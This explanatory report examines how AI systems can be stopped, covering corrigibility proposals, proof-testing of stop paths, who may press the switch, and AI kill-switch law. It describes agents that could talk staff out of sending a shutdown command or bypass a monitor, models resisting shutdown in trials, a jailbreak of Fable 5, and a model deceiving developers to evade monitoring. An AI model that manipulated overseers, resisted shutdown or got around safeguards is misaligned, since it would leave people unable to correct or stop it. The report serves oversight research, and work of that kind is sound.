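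The agent also needs to know for certain whether anyone has given the command. If some doubt always remains, checking again slightly improves its obedience score, and no amount of work can outweigh that gain, so it could spend all day checking. A clearer rule would count only messages with a valid digital signature.

An agent that always obeys the shutdown command is still free to prevent people from sending it. The agent scores 1 for obedience either way, but it scores 10 for work if nobody sends the command and 0 if somebody does. It therefore has a reason to reassure worried staff, truthfully or not, before they send it.

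### Five ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to close such gaps by ranking five goals:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working as well as before.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each goal has its own score, with weights far enough apart that a lower goal can't outweigh a higher one. Finite weights are enough for a single decision because Nayebi caps the value of the task. He proves that the agent's best policy is always to wait for approval, whatever the agent and the person know. This avoids the surprising results that Garber and colleagues found, but somebody has to approve everything. At four orders a minute, the shop would need a person to answer every 15 seconds, and the agent would be little faster than that person.

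The off-switch score penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, so an agent that repaired a broken switch would lose points. Penalising only reductions would solve this.

Nayebi also allows for imperfect training. For a single decision, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the errors in its learned scores and its planning. This limit is about 4 per cent per decision with weights of 20, 10, 5, 4 and 1, task values between −1 and 1, errors of at most 0.01 in the total score and in planning, and the most favourable penalties the theorem allows. The true rate could be far lower, but a 4 per cent limit would be a weak guarantee for a safety system.

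Over many decisions, the problem with a finite bonus returns, because later rewards add up. If the agent values each round γ times as much as the one before it, all later rounds together can be worth up to γ/(1 − γ) times a single round. Nayebi's theorem for repeated decisions requires each safety margin to be more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest score for a round. But the smallest margin is always less than a quarter of that score, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which puts γ below 1/9. The guarantee therefore covers only an agent that values the next round less than a ninth as much as this one, and few useful agents would be so short-sighted.

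Nayebi also acknowledges that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever misbehave. But checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so inspectors could certify an agent for a limited period and then check it again.

### What happens when the trigger is unreliable

The proposals respond very differently to a trigger that gives false signals, has broken, or is open to influence.

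| Proposal | Noisy trigger | Broken trigger | Trigger the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Leaves it alone | Won't pay for repairs | Gains nothing by influencing it, but may damage it by accident |
| Safe interruptibility | Learns normally unless stops are constant | Has no reason to repair it | Doesn't learn to avoid stops, but might plan to |
| Off-switch game | Bypasses it if errors are too common | Pays for repairs if stops are informative | May gain by controlling what people know |
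| Incomplete preferences | Leaves it alone | Won't pay for repairs | Leaves it alone if interfering costs something |
| Goal of shutdown | Welcomes the extra stops | Repairs it or finds another way to shut down | Tries to cause a stop |
| Absolute priority | Obeys every false command | Has no command to obey | May prevent the command, unless another goal forbids it |

Noise matters most in the off-switch game, where the agent may bypass a faulty trigger for the same reason that people do. Suppose 1 act in 100 is bad, and a monitor stops 80 per cent of bad acts and 5 per cent of good ones. If good acts are worth 10 and bad ones −8, acting without the monitor is worth 9.82 on average and using it is worth 9.39. The agent will use the monitor only if the monitor stops fewer than about 0.65 per cent of good acts. If a bad act is worth −1,000 instead of −8, acting without the monitor is worth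 −0.1 on average and using it is worth 7.4, so the agent keeps it. Whether the agent tolerates false stops therefore depends on how much harm it expects a bad act could do, and an agent with the wrong values may badly underestimate that harm.

The agent in the off-switch game has a reason to get a broken trigger repaired. In the first example, waiting for a faultless person was worth 5 and acting alone was worth 1, so the agent would give up as much as 4 to have the switch fixed. Of the other agents, only the one that wants to be shut down has a reason to give up anything for the repair.

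Combining proposals can cover some of these weaknesses. If the agent ranks obedience above all work, and the designer compensates it for stopping, it scores 1 for obedience and 10 for work whether or not the command arrives. It then has no reason to talk staff out of sending the command, and once they send it, no amount of unfinished work can justify ignoring it. The agent would still obey a forged command and wouldn't repair a broken button, so the shop would need to authenticate the command and maintain the button.

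## Testing the switch and deciding who may press it

The calculations so far have assumed that each proof test finds every hidden fault, which few real tests do.

### What a proof test must exercise

A proof test should begin at the real input and end at the real final element. On the conveyor, somebody presses the button while the belt carries its normal load and checks that the belt stops in the expected time. A test with the belt already stopped would show only that the button's contact opens, not that the contactor can interrupt the motor's current. If there are two contactors, staff must check each one separately, because either can stop the belt alone and the belt would still stop if one had failed.

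The online shop can test its agent's off-switch by revoking the keys a running agent is using and then trying to place an order with those keys. A message confirming the revocation isn't enough, because some services accept a revoked key until it expires.

Suppose that yearly tests reveal 70 per cent of a part's hidden faults, and the other 30 per cent remain until the company replaces the part after ten years. The formula λT/2 applies to both groups, but T is one year for the first and ten years for the second. If λ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the illustrative rate used earlier for the contactor, the PFD is:

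0.7 × λ × 8,760/2 + 0.3 × λ × 87,600/2 ≈ 0.0015 + 0.0066 ≈ 0.008

With perfect tests, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be about 0.002. The PFD also rises with age, from about 0.002 in the first year to about 0.014 in the tenth.

| Arrangement | Average PFD |
|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds 70% of faults | 0.0081 |
| Same test every six months | 0.0073 |
| Yearly test, with a new part after five years | 0.0048 |
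| Yearly test that finds 90% of faults | 0.0042 |

Doubling the number of tests barely helps, because the extra tests miss the same faults. Improving the test nearly halves the PFD.

Staff often bypass a stop path while they test it so that the system can keep running. Bypassing it for an hour each year adds only about 0.0001 to the PFD, but forgetting to remove the bypass can add far more. If staff leave it in place after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, the stop is disabled 1 per cent of the time. This adds 0.01 to the PFD, more than all the part's own faults add. Testing more often doesn't reduce that figure, because staff can forget the bypass after each test.

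It would help if the bypass expired after a few hours and a second person pressed the button once the bypass was off. A test that stops the belt needs no bypass, so the end of a shift is a good time to run it.

### How many trials a claim needs

The earlier figure of about 3,000 successful trials for a PFD below 0.001 is rounded from 2,995. If the shop's revocation service worked exactly 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent when n is 2,995. After that many trials without a failure, the shop can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at least 99.9 per cent. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim.

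Running 2,995 trials takes about 50 hours at one trial a minute. A single conveyor tested once a year would need almost 3,000 years. A company with 1,000 belts could collect the same number in three years if the belts and their upkeep are alike.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real emergency. Both assumptions are doubtful when the trials measure whether an AI model complies with a shutdown request. Suppose a company runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model complies in all 3,000 runs. If the model's response depends mainly on the scenario, this is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent.

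Small differences between the trial and the emergency can matter too. Perez notes that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials in their maths problem experiment. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. A company that tested one placement and used the other would measure the wrong failure rate, however many trials it ran.

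The trials may leave out some emergencies. Suppose a model always complies in the 99 per cent of emergencies that the trials represent and always refuses in the rest. Its failure rate is 1 per cent, but no number of those trials will reveal it. The missing emergencies are probably among the worst, because a company can't safely give a model a real opportunity to do great harm. The model may also recognise a trial as a test. Each new version of the model needs new trials.

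Trials therefore provide much more evidence about the revocation service than about the model's willingness to stop. The most informative trial is probably a drill on the live system, with many copies running and no warning to the employee on duty. The shop can then time the whole process from the first alarm to the last order.

### Why people don't press

A drill also tests the person at the button, who may be the least reliable part of the stop path. When the escalator at Davis station trapped a man in February 2026, two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, according to Perez. They were willing to help but didn't use the stop button. About twenty minutes passed before anyone called for help. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority's advice that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency and should then call 911.

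On 31 July, after the authority's publicity campaign, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the stop button, and Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that she hurt her hand. The campaign may have helped, but the person who pressed the button was also riding just ahead of her, whereas the people who passed the man in February were on the staircase beside the escalator.

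Training and clear authority don't guarantee that people will act either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around) if their approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. Perez, citing a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report, says that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. If people used an off-switch in only 3 per cent of the cases that called for it, its PFD would be 0.97 even with perfect hardware.

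Pilots have the controls, the training and a rule to follow. They may continue an unstable approach because most still end in a safe landing, so they learn from experience that continuing works. Perez says the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

People who supervise automated systems may also fail to act because they tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong, and because their attention fades when they rarely have to do anything. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff had an alert and the means to act on it, but they assumed their agents' scanning was part of a test.

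The shop can make the decision easier by writing down in advance which readings require a stop, so the employee on duty doesn't have to judge whether the danger is serious enough. It can also promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake. If nobody answers an alarm within a few minutes, the agent should pause automatically.

### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez studied how often anyone or anything intervened in AI incidents, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which held 1,480 reported incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the other 1,400. Each model read up to eight news reports per incident and, without seeing the other's answers, judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible.

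AI was incidental in 187 cases. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

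Built-in switches thus account for only 13 per cent of the stops, partly because the database tends to miss stops that came in time.

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases where no stop was made, one was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop would have required new technology or new legal authority.

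Perez classes 506 of those 632 as lacking legal authority, but this figure depends heavily on a coding rule under which the models had to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Each model cited the rule in more than 320 of the 506 cases. The rule probably matters much less for agents, where 30 of the 35 gaps were technical, though 35 is a small number of cases.

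The two models agreed in 91 per cent of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80 per cent on what stopped the system, and in 60 per cent on whether a stop was possible. Perez settled the disagreements partly by personal judgement and partly by rules fixed beforehand. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

The 80 per cent figure holds up better than the finer classifications. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share without a stop was 83 per cent. But the 80 per cent figure depends on what counts as a stop. Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a fatal crash counts, while a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child does not.

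Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

### Who may press

Noticing a danger, understanding it and controlling the system often fall to different people. Existing rules differ on who may stop a system, depending mainly on how easy the danger is to see and how much harm a mistaken stop can do.

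| Who may stop the system | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | Escalator | Needs no permission or expertise | Pranks, and bystanders who do nothing |
| Trained operators | Chemical plant | They know the safe order of shutdown | The person who sees the danger may lack authority |
| Company officers | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn within a day in 2016 | They control the system and can act quickly | Stopping costs their company money |
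| Government | Boeing 737 MAX | Can stop every operator at once | May act late or too broadly |

Some rules combine these groups. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of a unit order one. The employee's warning then reaches somebody who can act on it, but an inexperienced worker can't shut the unit down in the wrong sequence.

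Government agencies also differ in how fast they can act. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to order it. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court isn't feasible. The aviation regulator can ground aircraft immediately.

A power to shut things down quickly needs a quick way to correct mistakes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

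It makes sense to let any shop employee pause the agent, since a pause does little harm. The buyer on duty could revoke the agent's keys, and a director could have the hosting company suspend the whole account. If no director answers within ten minutes, the buyer should be able to request the suspension.

Physical equipment may need a stop that works for people without an account. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home, and proposes legally requiring such equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone can use.

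### A stop that could not be selective

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

Once the government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. The letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

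The stop worked, but it also cut off everyone the order hadn't named. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An operator can stop a system for only some users if it already has the information that separates them from the rest. Collecting everyone's nationality in advance would reduce their privacy, and it would help little if the next order concerned a different kind of group. Officials could choose a less disruptive measure if they asked companies beforehand which groups of users the companies can tell apart.

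Whether this stop was also spurious is disputed. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding, so outsiders can't weigh the two positions properly.

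The parties also had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be to justify a stop. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

A scale like this would let a government announce its threshold in advance. Companies shouldn't set that threshold alone, since they lose money whenever a system is stopped.

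### Conditions for restarting

Anthropic's models returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Before the restart, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and government researchers tested it. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, so a false alarm usually gives the user a weaker answer instead of none.

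Aviation has a more settled procedure for returning grounded aircraft to service. The US regulator lifted its 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, but required new software, specified corrections to each aircraft, and new pilot training before flights resumed. After battery faults grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, operators had to modify the battery system before flying it again. Perez points out that neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish. The aircraft could fly once the regulator accepted that the operators had removed the danger.

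That seems like a good rule for AI systems, whose behaviour may never be fully explained. OpenAI followed a weaker rule when it resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet within a day.

Before the shop restarts its agent, staff should find out why it ordered too much, or at least add a limit that would have prevented it. They should also confirm that the old keys and scheduled jobs are gone and test the off-switch again from end to end. The agent can then restart with a low spending limit. The person who approves the restart shouldn't be someone who loses sales while the agent is off.

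### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found seven with binding stopping requirements: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system in operation. Among the other four, the Californian act makes a developer revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output.

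**European Union.** Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

Public authorities may not press the button themselves, but they can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system. The Act doesn't specify what evidence justifies pressing the button or who may approve a restart. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

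**United States.** No federal AI law gives anyone the power to stop a running system, and the June order to Anthropic was an export control. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order these steps after a defined incident.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the stop would remain in force meanwhile. The bill sets no time limit on a stop and no conditions for ending one. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to a House subcommittee. Perez lists it as not enacted as of early October. In November, the guide to AI kill switches by Feldgoise and colleagues also linked to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and to kill-switch legislation from Representative Kean. Any of these bills that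 hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. An executive order in September 2026 revived parts of the bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order asks experts to consider an off-switch alongside independent audits, but doesn't yet require one. On 23 September, Newsom announced experts to help carry out the order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

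A separate California law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The law gives the officials who receive the report no power to stop the model.

**United Kingdom.** Perez found that Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and therefore no British equivalent of Article 14.
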